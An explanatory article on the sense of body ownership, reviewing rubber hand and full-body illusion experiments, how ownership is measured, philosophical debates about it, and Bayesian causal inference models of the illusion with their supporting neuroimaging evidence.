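# The sense of body ownership and how far it can be specified functionally

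## What the sense of body ownership is and how it is measured

The sense of body ownership is the experience of a hand, a limb or a whole body as one's own. It distinguishes seeing one's own hand on a table from seeing someone else's hand there. Most people never notice it because it hardly ever varies. It comes to attention mainly when it fails, as in patients with damage to the right side of the brain who insist that their left arm belongs to another person. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, bodily self-awareness was long a subject for phenomenologists, philosophers who study lived experience. Many psychologists and neuroscientists began studying it only after 1998, when a rubber hand experiment gave them a way to alter it in healthy people.

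Researchers now know a good deal about what causes the experience of body ownership, but they disagree about what the experience is. In particular, they disagree about how much of it could be described in another being, such as an animal or a robot, without knowing how anything feels to that being.

### The rubber hand illusion

A participant sits at a table with the left hand resting palm down behind a screen. The experimenter places a life-sized rubber left hand in view, also palm down and pointing the same way, and asks the participant to keep looking at it. The experimenter then uses two small paintbrushes to stroke both hands at once, on the same finger and in the same direction. Most people report that they feel the touch on the rubber hand, where they see it, and that the rubber hand seems to be theirs. Christos, Mulholland and colleagues (2025), in *The curious transference of sensations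 in the ‘mismatched-palm’ rubber hand illusion*, call the first effect visual capture of touch and the second ownership. In most cases 10 to 12 seconds of stroking are enough, according to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* (2023).

Participants in the rubber hand illusion know throughout that the hand is rubber. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the feeling of ownership (experiencing a hand as one's own) from the judgement of ownership (believing that it is). The illusion gives people the feeling without the judgement, which is why researchers word their questions with "as if".

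Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported the effect in a one-page paper in 1998. In their first experiment, ten participants each watched the stroking for ten minutes, then described the experience freely and rated nine statements. *The rubber hand illusion questionnaire* (Tosi, Kalckert and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the three statements that described the expected effects. One is that the touch seemed to occur where the participant saw the brush on the rubber hand, another is that this brush seemed to cause the touch, and the third is "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". The other six describe experiences that the set-up should not produce, and were included to identify people who agree with everything. Eight of the ten participants used words of ownership in their free descriptions without prompting.

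Botvinick and Cohen suspected that the brain reconciles the seen touch with the felt one by distorting its estimate of where the hidden hand lies. To test this in a second experiment, they asked participants to close their eyes and slide the right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left index finger, both before and after a long period of stroking. After synchronous stroking, participants stopped on average 23 mm nearer to the rubber hand than before. In a control group, for whom the two brushes moved slightly out of step, reaches shifted 13 mm in the opposite direction. The synchronous group reported having the illusion for 42 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent in the control group, and the longer people said it had lasted, the further their reaches had shifted.

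Botvinick and Cohen concluded that a match between the senses can be enough to make someone attribute an object to themselves, but that their experiment did not show what makes some matches relevant to the self and others irrelevant. Much of the later work changes one part of the set-up at a time to find out.

### What the illusion depends on

The two touches have to come close together in time. The literature often gives a limit of about 300 milliseconds, based partly on an experiment by Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki (2009), *Rubber Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*. They showed 18 male students the rubber hand on a screen, with the video delayed by 100 to 600 milliseconds, and stroked the real and rubber hands for three minutes at each delay. At the shortest delay, participants rated their agreement that the seen brush was causing the touch at about 2 on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement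 fell as the delay grew, and at 600 milliseconds it no longer differed reliably from zero. Ratings of the ownership statement, however, did not change reliably with the delay. Shimada and colleagues thought that culture might play a part, since another study with Japanese participants had also found little effect on that item. The experiment therefore supports a time limit for felt touch, from which a limit for ownership can only be inferred. Later work does find that the illusion breaks down at around the same delay, with some weakening at shorter delays.

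The illusion depends on where the strokes fall as well as when. *Over my fake body*, a review of such experiments by Kilteni, Maselli and colleagues (2015), reports that stroking the index finger of one hand and the little finger of the other abolishes the illusion even when the strokes coincide. The rubber hand must also lie in a plausible posture. *Scrambled body differentiates body part ownership from the full body illusion* cites a finding that the illusion failed with a hand turned 90 degrees, but also a study in which a left rubber hand worked better at 90 degrees, which a real left hand can easily manage, than at 180 or 270, which it cannot. So the angle itself seems to matter less than whether the participant's own hand could take that position.

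Results on distance are less consistent. Several experiments found that the illusion fades when the hands are more than about 30 cm apart, but at least one found no difference between 15 and 45 cm. *Rubber hands in space*, by Kalckert, Perera and colleagues (2019), may partly explain the disagreement. When they moved the rubber hand from 13 to 38 cm to the side of the real one, the median ownership rating among 55 participants fell from 1 to 0. The rating for felt touch fell only from 2 to 1.5, too small a change to count as reliable. Experiments that ask mainly about touch and experiments that ask mainly about ownership could therefore disagree about distance without either being wrong. Direction also mattered. With 44 new participants, Kalckert and colleagues placed the rubber hand straight ahead, 75 cm beyond the fingertips of a fully outstretched arm, and the median ownership rating was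 still 0.75.

The object has to look like a hand, though how closely is debatable. In *Hands only illusion*, Tsakiris, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) compared a realistic rubber hand with a plain wooden block, which they reshaped in three stages into a wooden hand. Participants experienced ownership only of the realistic hand. Tsakiris and colleagues infer that matching touches are not sufficient, and that the brain also compares the object with a stored model of the body. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* (2022) lists studies in which wooden hands, metal robot hands and hands of another skin colour all produced the illusion, which would mean that shape is what matters. Tosi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a balloon replaced the hand. The 40 participants tended to agree that they felt the touch on the balloon, but to deny that the balloon was part of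 them.

The rubber hand illusion can be produced without brushes. Kilteni and colleagues describe versions in which the participant moves a hidden finger and sees the rubber finger move with it, and others in which merely seeing a fake hand where the real one lies produces some ownership. In another version, the participant wears a blindfold. The experimenter moves the participant's left index finger so that it touches a rubber hand, and touches the participant's right hand at the same moments. After some seconds, most people have the impression of touching their own hand. The illusion therefore depends on something more general than a seen brushstroke that agrees with a felt one.

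Some people do not experience the rubber hand illusion. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, put the share at 20 to 25 per cent of healthy people, but the figure depends on the criterion. *Neurophysiological Correlates of the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2017) tested 52 volunteers and kept the 32 who clearly affirmed ownership and rejected the control statements, which excluded nearly 40 per cent. *The rubber hand illusion evaluated using different stimulation modalities* (2023) counts as non-responders only people whose average rating is zero or lower. It reports 18.5 per cent for brushstrokes, but notes that any such cut-off is arbitrary. One probable cause, which Chancel and Ehrsson (2020) mention in *Which hand is mine?*, is that people differ in how much they rely on vision and how much on proprioception, the sense of limb position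 that comes from muscles, joints and skin. People who rely more on proprioception will be less susceptible to the illusion.

Both of these studies by Chancel and Ehrsson excluded people who did not experience the illusion. This common practice is reasonable, because such people tend to answer at random when they have to judge fine differences in ownership. But it means that some of the most precise measurements describe people who are susceptible to the illusion, not people in general. Susceptible people also differ in what they experience. Valenzuela Moguillansky, O'Regan and Petitmengin (2013), in *Exploring the subjective experience of the "rubber hand" illusion*, interviewed participants in detail and found subtle variations and stages that they would have missed with a yes-or-no question.

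### Three measures

The questionnaire is the most direct measure and records what people will affirm about their experience. Participants rate each statement from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement), and researchers compare ratings between illusion and control statements, or between synchronous and asynchronous stroking.

Tosi and colleagues analyzed pooled answers to the statements from 195 people. After synchronous stroking, the average ownership rating was modest, at about 0.6, and individual answers varied widely. Ownership ratings correlated with ratings of felt touch at between 0.64 and 0.72. But they correlated almost as strongly, at up to 0.65, with ratings of the control statement about one's real hand "turning rubbery". If the control ratings partly reflect the illusion, or if the illusion ratings partly reflect people's readiness to agree, then subtracting one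 from the other does not isolate ownership cleanly. Some researchers suspect that suggestion accounts for much of what people report.

A second measure is the pointing test, or a visual version of it in which people indicate where the hidden hand seems to be. The error towards the rubber hand is called proprioceptive drift. Because it doesn't depend on people describing their experience, many researchers treated it for years as an objective stand-in for ownership. That now looks doubtful. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011), in *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, measured drift at intervals during the stroking and concluded that it and the feeling of ownership "do not go hand in hand". Abdulkarim and Ehrsson, in *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling of limb ownership*, found that people with stronger illusions showed more drift as long as the real hand stayed still (a correlation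 of 0.56). When a device moved the real hand away from the rubber one during the experiment, the correlation fell to 0.12, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a recent review, Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026), in *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, suggest that drift may reflect a low-level correction of felt position, which can happen in people who feel no ownership. However, Tosi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which drift and reported illusion correlate positively. These findings are compatible, because drift and ownership could often occur together if they have a common cause. Drift remains a good measure of where people take their hand to be.

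The third measure is the body's response to threat. The experimenter brings a knife or a syringe to the rubber hand, or bends one of its fingers back, while electrodes on the participant's real fingers record skin conductance. Arousal increases sweating within a few seconds, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. A knife is alarming whoever it approaches, so researchers test for ownership by comparing the response after synchronous stroking with the response to the same threat after asynchronous stroking.

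### Whole bodies

All three measures also work for illusions about an entire body. In *If I Were You*, Petkova and Ehrsson (2008) fixed two cameras at the eyes of a male mannequin, pointing down its body, and sent the video to a headset worn by the participant. Participants who looked down saw the mannequin's belly where their own should have been. The experimenter stroked both bellies with short rods for two minutes. The 32 participants agreed that the mannequin's body felt like theirs when the strokes coincided, but did not agree when the strokes were out of step. Women agreed as readily as men.

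To check the reports, Petkova and Ehrsson drew a knife across the mannequin's abdomen in front of ten participants. Skin conductance rose more after synchronous stroking than after asynchronous stroking, and more for the knife than for a spoon of the same size. When they repeated the test on twelve people with a green box as big as the mannequin, synchronous stroking made no difference to the response. Stroking only the mannequin's and participant's hands was enough to raise the response to a knife at the abdomen, so ownership seems to spread from the stroked part to the rest of the body. The groups were small, but the controls are well chosen. If people had only learned to associate the sight of a touch with the feel of one, synchronous stroking should have raised the response for the box too.

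In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007) showed participants a virtual body from behind, standing in front of them. The experimenter stroked each participant's real back while the participant watched the stroking on the virtual one. In the best-known version, the virtual body is a live video of the participant. Participants felt as if the body in front were their own, and they judged themselves to be nearer to it than they were. To measure this error in location, experimenters usually move the participant back about a metre and a half and ask them to walk to where they had been standing.

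Researchers dispute whether this is the same phenomenon as the mannequin illusion. Kilteni and colleagues class it with out-of-body experiences and use the term "ownership illusion" only for cases in which an object comes to feel like part of one's body and the source of one's sensations. Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, consider it the more revealing case. They distinguish owning a part of the body from "global ownership" of a whole body, and argue that only global ownership gives access to the simplest form of self-consciousness.

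### Agency and self-location

Ownership is easy to confuse with two other experiences that normally accompany it. One is the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling a movement. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the arm is their own but not that they are moving it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that many people with paralysis still experience their limbs as their own. Ownership also arises without agency in the classic rubber hand illusion, where the participant does not move. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, therefore treat ownership and agency as separable even in the moving version of the illusion. In a later study of 117 people, *The Onset Time of the Ownership Sensation*, Kalckert and Ehrsson (2017) measured how long ownership took to appear in that version. It took about as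 long when participants moved the finger themselves (22.8 seconds) as when somebody else moved it for them (23.2 seconds).

Self-location is the sense of where one is. It usually coincides with the place of the body one owns, so researchers need separate statements to measure each. Guterstam, Larsson and colleagues (2020), in *Duplication of the bodily self*, showed participants two bodies lying side by side, both from a first-person perspective, and touched the participants in time with touches on both bodies. Participants came to feel that they had two bodies at once. A sense of being in two places was much harder to produce. It did not appear when the experimenters put the two bodies in separate surroundings, and they found only preliminary signs of it in a final experiment that repeatedly switched the point of view.

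### Knowing whose leg it is

Philosophers came to ownership differently, through a peculiarity in how people know about their own bodies. Suppose several people sit around a small table with their legs tangled underneath. Someone who looks down, sees a pair of crossed legs and thinks "my legs are crossed" may have picked out a neighbour's legs. Someone who feels their legs crossed "from the inside", without looking, does not seem open to that mistake. They could be wrong that their legs are crossed, but it would make no sense for them to ask whether the legs they feel crossed are their own. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011), it arises because the person does not first notice some crossed legs and then identify them as their own.

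The standard objection imagines a surgeon connecting the nerves from B's legs to A's brain, so that A feels from the inside that B's legs are crossed and takes them to be A's own. If this is possible, the immunity depends on the fact that each person's brain happens to be connected to the nerves of only one body. Gareth Evans, the philosopher who did most to extend the idea from thoughts to bodies, could accept this and call the immunity merely *de facto*, meaning that it holds for people as they are actually built. Pain may be a stronger case, because it is hard to describe any situation in which someone feels a pain and is wrong about who is feeling it.

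The rubber hand illusion seems to be a counterexample to immunity that needs no surgery, because people ascribe to themselves a hand that is not theirs. Defenders of immunity reply that these people are relying partly on sight, which most philosophers assume carries no such guarantee. Some make exceptions, such as Evans, who held that someone who sees a tree ahead cannot wonder whether it is they who are standing in front of it. Similarly, a person who closes one eye and sees the side of a nose can hardly doubt whose nose it is. These exceptions concern sight under ordinary conditions, though, and the illusion depends on a hidden hand and a rubber substitute, so the defenders' reply can stand. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a visual contribution is enough to cancel immunity, little of what people ordinarily know about their bodies will have it, because the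 brain uses vision all the time to estimate limb position.

### Functional specification and the seven features

A functional specification defines a state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, without mentioning how it feels. For example, a thermostat starts calling for heat when the room temperature falls below the set level. This state turns the boiler on, unless the thermostat is also in its holiday setting, and ends when the room has warmed up. These relations fully define the state, so a bending metal strip, a microchip or a caretaker with a thermometer and a switch could fill the role.

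Someone who comes in from the snow can be described in the same way as the thermostat, as being in a state that low temperature causes and that sends them towards the radiator. A description of feeling would instead try to convey what the cold is like for them, including the ache in their fingers and how it dulls as they warm. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a sufficiently detailed functional specification would leave any of this out. The argument is easier to follow for ownership if we first separate its features, so the table lists seven that people have in mind when they speak of it.

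| Feature | What it is | Example from the rubber hand illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Treating signals from different senses as coming from one body part | The brush that the participant sees and the brush that they feel seem to be a single brush. |
| Boundary | Sorting objects into those that can be part of the body and those that cannot | People accept a realistic rubber hand and reject a wooden block, although the strokes match equally well. |
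| Relocation | A shift of felt touch and felt position towards the object | Asked to point to the hidden hand, the participant points too close to the rubber one. |
| Control | The use of a body part in planning and guiding action | In some experiments, though not in all, participants who reach with the hidden hand err as if it lay nearer to the rubber one. |
| Protection | The priority that a body part has in defence against threat | The participant sweats when a knife comes down towards the rubber hand. |
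| Self-attribution | The availability of "this is mine" to judgement and report | The participant agrees with the statement that it felt as if the rubber hand were their own. |
| Felt mineness | A supposed distinctive feeling of a body part being one's own | Besides feeling touch on the rubber hand, the participant seems to feel that the hand is *theirs*. |

The usual measures cover this list unevenly. Drift is used to assess relocation, the skin response to assess protection, and the questionnaire to assess self-attribution. The only measure of felt mineness is what people report, and those reports are hard to interpret. A participant who agrees that the rubber hand felt like theirs may be describing a distinct feeling, or may be using the closest words they have for a change in where they feel the touch and their hand.

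## Ownership as the inference that sight, touch and posture have one source

According to the most fully worked-out view of ownership, a participant who agrees that the rubber hand felt like theirs is reporting the result of a calculation about causes. The brain receives many sensory signals at once and has to work out which of them come from the same thing. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy because the dummy's mouth moves in time with the words and is close to the ventriloquist. In the rubber hand illusion, the participant sees and feels the brush strokes at the same time, and the rubber hand lies close to where they feel their hidden hand to be. The simplest explanation of these signals is that there is only one hand. On this view, a person experiences the rubber hand as their own when their brain settles on that explanation. Henrik Ehrsson, Marie Chancel, Wei Ji Ma,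 Ladan Shams, Konstantina Kilteni and Mel Slater have each defended some version of it.

The calculation doesn't have to involve any belief, any more than the audience has to believe that the dummy can talk.

The view explains why the illusion depends on the timing of the strokes, the finger they land on, the distance between the hands and the posture of the rubber hand. All of these are evidence about whether the seen hand and the felt hand are the same. The view would also explain why the illusion affects more than what people report. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022) lists experiments in which the illusion biased pointing movements and altered how people felt their own touch. In a virtual reality version, a threat to the virtual hand activated the motor cortex. If the brain has identified the seen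 hand with the felt hand, this should affect every system that uses information about where the hand is.

### A prediction about hands that nobody touches

Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, turned this idea into the first causal inference model of the rubber hand illusion. A causal inference model computes how probable it is that two signals have one source, and combines them if so. Theirs has four inputs: where the rubber hand appears to be, where the real hand feels to be, when the seen stroke falls and when the felt stroke falls. All four are slightly inaccurate, so even a single hand would produce some mismatch between them. The model works out how likely the actual mismatch would be if there were one source, and how likely if there were two. It then combines these likelihoods with a prior, *p*, which is the probability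 of one source before any signal arrives:

P(one source, given the signals) = *p* × P(signals, given one source) / [*p* × P(signals, given one source) + (1 − *p*) × P(signals, given two sources)]

Samad and colleagues set *p* at 0.5. The result of the inference also determines where the hand should feel as if it is. If there is one source, the best estimate of its position is an average of the seen and felt positions that gives more weight to the more precise sense. Each weight is proportional to the inverse square of that sense's standard deviation, which they set at 1 mm for vision and 15 mm for proprioception, so vision gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. If there are two sources, the best estimate is the felt position alone. The final estimate averages these two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis.

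In 100,000 simulated trials, the model usually inferred one source when the strokes were synchronous, and it inferred two when they were half a second to a second apart. The illusion weakened as the rubber hand moved away from the real one and began to vanish at about 30 cm, close to the 27.5 cm limit that an earlier experiment found in people.

The agreement about distance is less impressive than it looks, because the model's limit of 30 cm depends heavily on a choice that was meant to be neutral. Calculating how likely two separate hands are to lie a certain distance apart requires a range of places where they might be, and Samad and colleagues made this range very wide so as not to favour any position. But widening the range makes any given gap less likely if there are two hands, and so makes a single hand more probable by comparison. On their own figure for proprioception, a gap of 16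 cm is more than ten standard deviations, and the model can attribute it to one hand only because the range is so wide.

A better test came from the model's prediction that some people should experience the illusion just by looking at the rubber hand. Most researchers at the time thought synchronous touch was necessary. According to the model, even when neither hand is stroked, the seen position of the rubber hand and the felt position of the real one can be enough to infer a single source if the hands are fairly close and proprioception is imprecise.

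In their first experiment, Samad and colleagues asked 63 students whether a rubber hand felt like their own as soon as they saw it, before any stroking. On a scale from −3 to +3, 73 per cent gave a positive rating, and the median was 2. In a second experiment, 15 of 17 participants who simply looked at a well-placed rubber hand reported ownership. Another 17 saw the hand hanging from a shelf about a metre away with its fingers pointing down, and their median rating was −3. When the experimenter pretended to cut a finger of the rubber hand with scissors, skin conductance rose more for the well-placed hand than for the hanging one, and more than when the scissors approached an empty space.

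These results make it hard to argue that touch is necessary, but the size of the effect is in doubt. A median of 2 before any touch is surprisingly high, given that the pooled average after synchronous stroking is about 0.6 in the data of Tosi and colleagues. In a published exchange with the reviewers of a later paper, Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma report much lower ratings from people who only look at a rubber hand, well below those after synchronous stroking. The evidence from drift is also weaker than it first appears. Participants whom nobody stroked pointed reliably closer to the rubber hand than before, and a group who never saw a rubber hand did not, but Samad and colleagues report no direct comparison between the two groups.

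Drift raises another difficulty. The model gives vision nearly all the weight, so people who are sure that they see and feel the same hand should point almost exactly at the rubber one, but Botvinick and Cohen's participants shifted by only 23 mm. Samad and colleagues interpret drift as the result of vision recalibrating the position sense, an effect that persists in a test where the rubber hand is out of sight. This is plausible, but it means drift doesn't directly measure the model's position estimate.

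### A criterion that moves

*Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* (Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma, 2022) tests the view more strictly by fitting a model to each participant's answers. It deals only with timing, keeping the rubber hand's position and appearance constant.

Suppose that a robot taps the rubber hand and another taps the hidden real hand, with a true delay *s* between them. The participant's brain registers a delay *x*, which scatters around *s* with a standard deviation σ. The worse the view, the larger σ is. The observer in the model has to decide between two explanations of *x*:

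- If both taps come from one hand, the true delay is zero. Then *x* has a normal distribution around zero with variance σ².
- If they come from two sources, the true delay could be long or short. The model gives it a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σs, so *x* has a wider distribution, with variance σs² + σ².

Taking the logarithm of the odds of one source against two gives

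*d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + ½ ln((σs² + σ²)/σ²) − *x*²σs² / (2σ²(σs² + σ²))

The first term is the prior. The second is a bonus for the explanation with one source, which makes the sharper prediction and so deserves more credit when *x* is small. The third grows with the square of the registered delay and counts against a single source. The observer answers "mine" when *d* is above zero, which is the same as saying that |*x*| is smaller than a criterion *k*, where

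*k*² = σ²(σs² + σ²)/σs² × [2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + ln((σs² + σ²)/σ²)]

The formula includes σ, so an observer who can't see well should tolerate longer delays, because a long registered delay may be due to the poor view. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma give the example of mistaking a partner's hand for one's own, which happens more easily in semi-darkness. In their rival model, the observer uses a fixed criterion whatever the viewing conditions.

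The study's average values are a prior of 0.8, a σ of 116 ms with a clear view and 178 ms with the noisiest one, and a σs of 348 ms, which matches the spread of delays in the experiment. These values give a *k* of about 275 ms with the clear view and about 417 ms with the noisiest one.

The share of "mine" answers depends on the chance that *x* falls within the criterion, between −*k* and +*k*, at a given true delay, and on how often the participant lapses and answers at random. The average lapse rate was 0.08, so participants answer at random on 8 per cent of trials, saying "mine" on half of them, and follow the rule on the other 92 per cent. At a true delay of 300 ms with a clear view, *x* falls within the criterion about 41.6 per cent of the time, so the share of "mine" answers is 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.416, or 42 per cent. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way. All are illustrations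 rather than data, and because they use average values, they may not match the average of real participants.

| True delay | Clear view, *k* = 275 ms | Noisy view, criterion moves to 417 ms | Noisy view, criterion stays at 275 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 94% | 94% | 85% |
| 150 ms | 83% | 90% | 73% |
| 300 ms | 42% | 72% | 45% |
| 500 ms | 6% | 33% | 14% |

With a fixed criterion, noise changes answers in both directions, because some synchronous taps seem out of step and some taps half a second apart seem close together. Over the seven delays in the experiment (zero, and three others with either hand tapped first), these changes nearly cancel, and the overall share of "mine" answers goes from 51 to 50 per cent. With a moving criterion, the share rises to 69 per cent. So if people take account of how well they can see, a worse view of the rubber hand should make them more likely to feel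 that it is theirs.

If this is right, the often-cited limit of about 300 ms for the illusion depends on how precisely a person can register the delay and on what they expect, so it is not a fixed property of the brain.

### How the model did

Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma recruited 18 people and kept the 15 who clearly experienced the rubber hand illusion in an initial test. In each trial, robots tapped the index fingers of the rubber hand and the real hand six times over 12 seconds. The taps either coincided or differed by 150, 300 or 500 ms, with either hand tapped first. Participants wore an augmented reality headset that turned 0, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels white from one frame to the next. After each trial, they answered yes or no to whether the rubber hand had felt like their own. Every combination of delay and visual noise came up 12 times in a shuffled order, giving 252 answers per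 person.

Participants said yes in 94 per cent of trials when the taps coincided and in about 20 per cent when they were half a second apart. Noise made yes answers more common overall, as the causal inference model predicts. It made almost no difference with synchronous taps (93, 96 and 95 per cent at the three levels). At half a second, yes answers rose with noise from 10 to 29 per cent when the real hand was touched first, and from 13 to 26 per cent when the rubber hand was. This looks much more like a moving criterion than a fixed one. But the standard test for whether the effect of noise depended on the delay fell just short of significance, and there were only 15 participants, so the pattern is only suggestive.

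The causal inference model, with its moving criterion, also did slightly better in the formal comparison. Both models have five adjustable numbers, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. On a measure similar to the share of variation explained, the causal inference model scored 0.62 and its rival 0.60. On the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, it was better by 65 points over the whole group (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 116), or about four points per person. In a further analysis, the probability that it describes more people than its rival does was 87 per cent.

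Some alternatives are harder to exclude. Participants could have learned a separate criterion for each noise level without calculating anything from σ, and their criterion would still change with the noise. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma think this is unlikely, because the noise levels were mixed together and participants were not told whether their answers were right, but they did not fit such a model.

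The best evidence for the model may be that its prediction about noise was hard to guess. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma report that when they presented the experiment at two conferences and two seminars, before showing the results, most of their colleagues expected the noise to weaken the illusion. Some participants said the same afterwards, although their own answers had shown the opposite.

The same approach seems to work for whole bodies. In *The Perception of the Whole*, Chancel, O'Kane and Ehrsson asked participants whether a mannequin's body felt like their own, again varying the delay and the visual noise. The causal inference model predicted their answers well, and better than the fixed criterion did. But the noise had only a weak effect on behaviour, so this is a less demanding test of the model than it might seem.

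### What makes it an inference about ownership

Defining ownership as the inference of a common source would wrongly include the ventriloquist's dummy. The brain attributes the voice and the dummy's moving mouth to one source by much the same calculation, but nobody feels that they own the dummy. Something else must distinguish the cases that produce ownership from those that don't.

A version of this problem appears in Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma's own data. In a second session, the same participants received the same kind of stimulation but judged only whether the seen and felt taps were simultaneous. The causal inference model fitted these answers too. The noise and lapse rates could be the same for both tasks as long as the prior differed, averaging 0.83 for ownership and 0.65 for simultaneity. People with a high prior in one task tended to have a high prior in the other (correlation 0.71).

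If we put both priors into the formula with a clear view and leave everything else as before, the criterion is about 286 ms for ownership and 230 ms for simultaneity. Someone who registers a delay of 250 ms should therefore say that the taps were out of step but that the hand was theirs. This fits the earlier finding that the illusion can survive delays that people notice. It also means that ownership cannot simply be the perception of synchrony.

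It's less clear how much can be concluded from the numbers. The two tasks used different ranges of delay, because a half-second delay was too obvious for judgements of simultaneity. A pilot study with ten people and the same delays in both tasks again found a higher prior for ownership, but no correlation between the tasks. More than half the participants reached the highest possible prior for ownership, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

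Liping Wang, a reviewer of the paper, asked how the two judgements differ if both use the same calculation. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma reply that the inferences are about different things. In the ownership task, "one source" means that a single hand is producing both the sight and the touch. In the simultaneity task, it means only that two brief events belong together, which could happen by coincidence and far from the body.

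This reply also deals with the dummy. Touch and proprioception, in ordinary life, come only from one's own body, whereas a voice and a moving mouth can have any source. When a person's brain identifies a seen object as the source of these bodily signals, it classes the object as part of that body. Ownership would then be the special case of causal inference in which at least one of the signals is bodily. This is a functional specification, because it refers only to where the signals come from, how the brain combines them and what happens as a result. It covers binding and relocation directly, and self-attribution to the extent that the model predicts when people will answer yes. The equations contain nothing that corresponds to felt mineness. Someone who believes in such a feeling could accept all of them and add that the feeling arises when *d* goes above zero.

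This account depends heavily on the prior, which nobody measured separately. Only one in seven trials in the experiment was synchronous, which would justify a prior of 0.14. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma inferred the value of 0.8 from the participants' answers, and they allow that it could represent a mistaken belief or a bias in how people respond. Zoltan Dienes, another of the reviewers, objected that if the brain had a system for identifying its own body, its prior for a rubber hand just put down on the table should be close to zero. The best response is probably that the rubber hand lies where the participant's own hand usually lies, and that seeing a hand there almost always means seeing one's own. But Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma accept that the figure may partly reflect what participants think the experiment calls for.

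### How far the boundary bends

A high prior for a well-placed hand and a low one for anything else would explain why the participants of Tsakiris and colleagues did not experience a wooden block as their own hand. But resemblance to a hand is not the only factor. In ten experiments with 234 people, which Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma describe to their reviewers, Arvid Guterstam and colleagues used no rubber hand. The experimenter stroked the participant's hidden hand and moved a second brush in time through the empty air above the table, as if stroking an invisible hand. Participants reported an invisible hand there, sweated more when a threat approached the empty space, and sensed their real hand as lying closer to it than before. The illusion disappeared when the experimenters put a block of wood in the space.

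So people can experience ownership of an invisible hand in empty space, but not of a block of wood. A causal inference account can explain this. Empty space lacks the evidence that a visible hand would provide, but unlike the block, it contains nothing that the brain has to explain as a different object. On this account, ownership depends on whether what people see is consistent with a hand being there, which it can be without looking like a hand. However, the model of Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma has no term for the object's appearance. If somebody fitted it to the invisible hand and the block, the prior would have to account for the whole difference.

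Complex touch can also offset the effect of distance on the rubber hand illusion. Litwin, Zybura and Motyka (2020), in *Tactile information counteracts the attenuation of rubber hand illusion*, slowly moved the hidden hands of 58 participants to either 8 or 24 cm from the rubber hand, without their noticing. They then gave no touch, simple repetitive strokes on one finger, or irregular strokes of varying length across three fingers. The greater distance weakened the illusion when there was no touch or only simple touch, but made no difference with the complex strokes. This is roughly what one would expect if the brain were weighing evidence, because two complex patterns are much less likely than two regular ones to match by chance.

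### What the brain is doing meanwhile

If ownership depends on a calculation of this kind, activity somewhere in the brain should vary with its result. Chancel, Iriye and Ehrsson (2022), in *Causal Inference of Body Ownership in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, looked for this activity using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They analysed scans from 30 people. Each participant watched a video of a rubber hand while a robot tapped their real hand, with the same seven delays as in the behavioural study. After each of 140 trials, they judged whether the rubber hand had felt like their own.

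The researchers first compared trials that ended in a yes with trials that ended in a no. Two areas that earlier studies had linked to the illusion were more active before a yes: the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe where signals from vision and touch converge, and the ventral premotor cortex, further forward, which helps to prepare movements. The taps were synchronous in 23 per cent of the yes trials but only 5 per cent of the no trials, so some of the difference in activity may reflect the taps themselves.

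Next, they fitted the causal inference model to each person's answers and searched for brain activity that rose and fell with the probability of the illusion. They found it in the left posterior parietal cortex. Contrary to their expectations, they found none in the premotor cortex, even with a lenient threshold, although recordings from monkeys had implicated that area. Parietal areas may weigh the evidence while premotor areas reflect the outcome, but a single null result is weak support for this interpretation.

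This study can't show that the brain uses a moving criterion, because participants in the scanner saw only one level of visual noise. When σ is constant, so is *k*, and the causal inference model makes the same predictions as a fixed-criterion model. Parietal activity followed how likely each person was to feel ownership at each delay, but using any model that fitted their answers equally well would have given the same result.

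Recordings of the brain's electrical activity show timing more precisely. In two experiments, *Neurophysiological Correlates of the Rubber Hand Illusion* found a weaker response during the illusion at about 330 ms, over the front and middle of the head, and lower alpha and beta power over frontal areas. A change that late would fit an inference from several signals better than a change in how the brain first registers a touch. But earlier studies reported conflicting results, which the paper attributes to differences in set-up and control conditions.

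Karolinska Institutet (2026) announced a study in which D'Angelo, Lanfranco, Chancel and Ehrsson report that the frequency of the alpha rhythm in the parietal lobe shapes how people perceive their bodies, by changing how the brain integrates bodily signals over time. In the model, this effect would most naturally act on σ, the precision with which a person registers a delay. If so, the work is promising because it would tie one of the model's adjustable numbers to something researchers can measure without asking anyone about ownership.

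An experiment from Granada suggests that the illusion also changes how the brain responds when only one sense is stimulated. In *I know it is not my hand* (Mind, Brain and Behavior Research Center, October 2026), researchers induced the illusion in 38 students, then presented either a light on the rubber hand without touch or a vibration on the real hand without the light. The light alone activated areas associated with touch, and the vibration alone activated areas associated with vision. Connections between sensory areas were also stronger than in a control condition.

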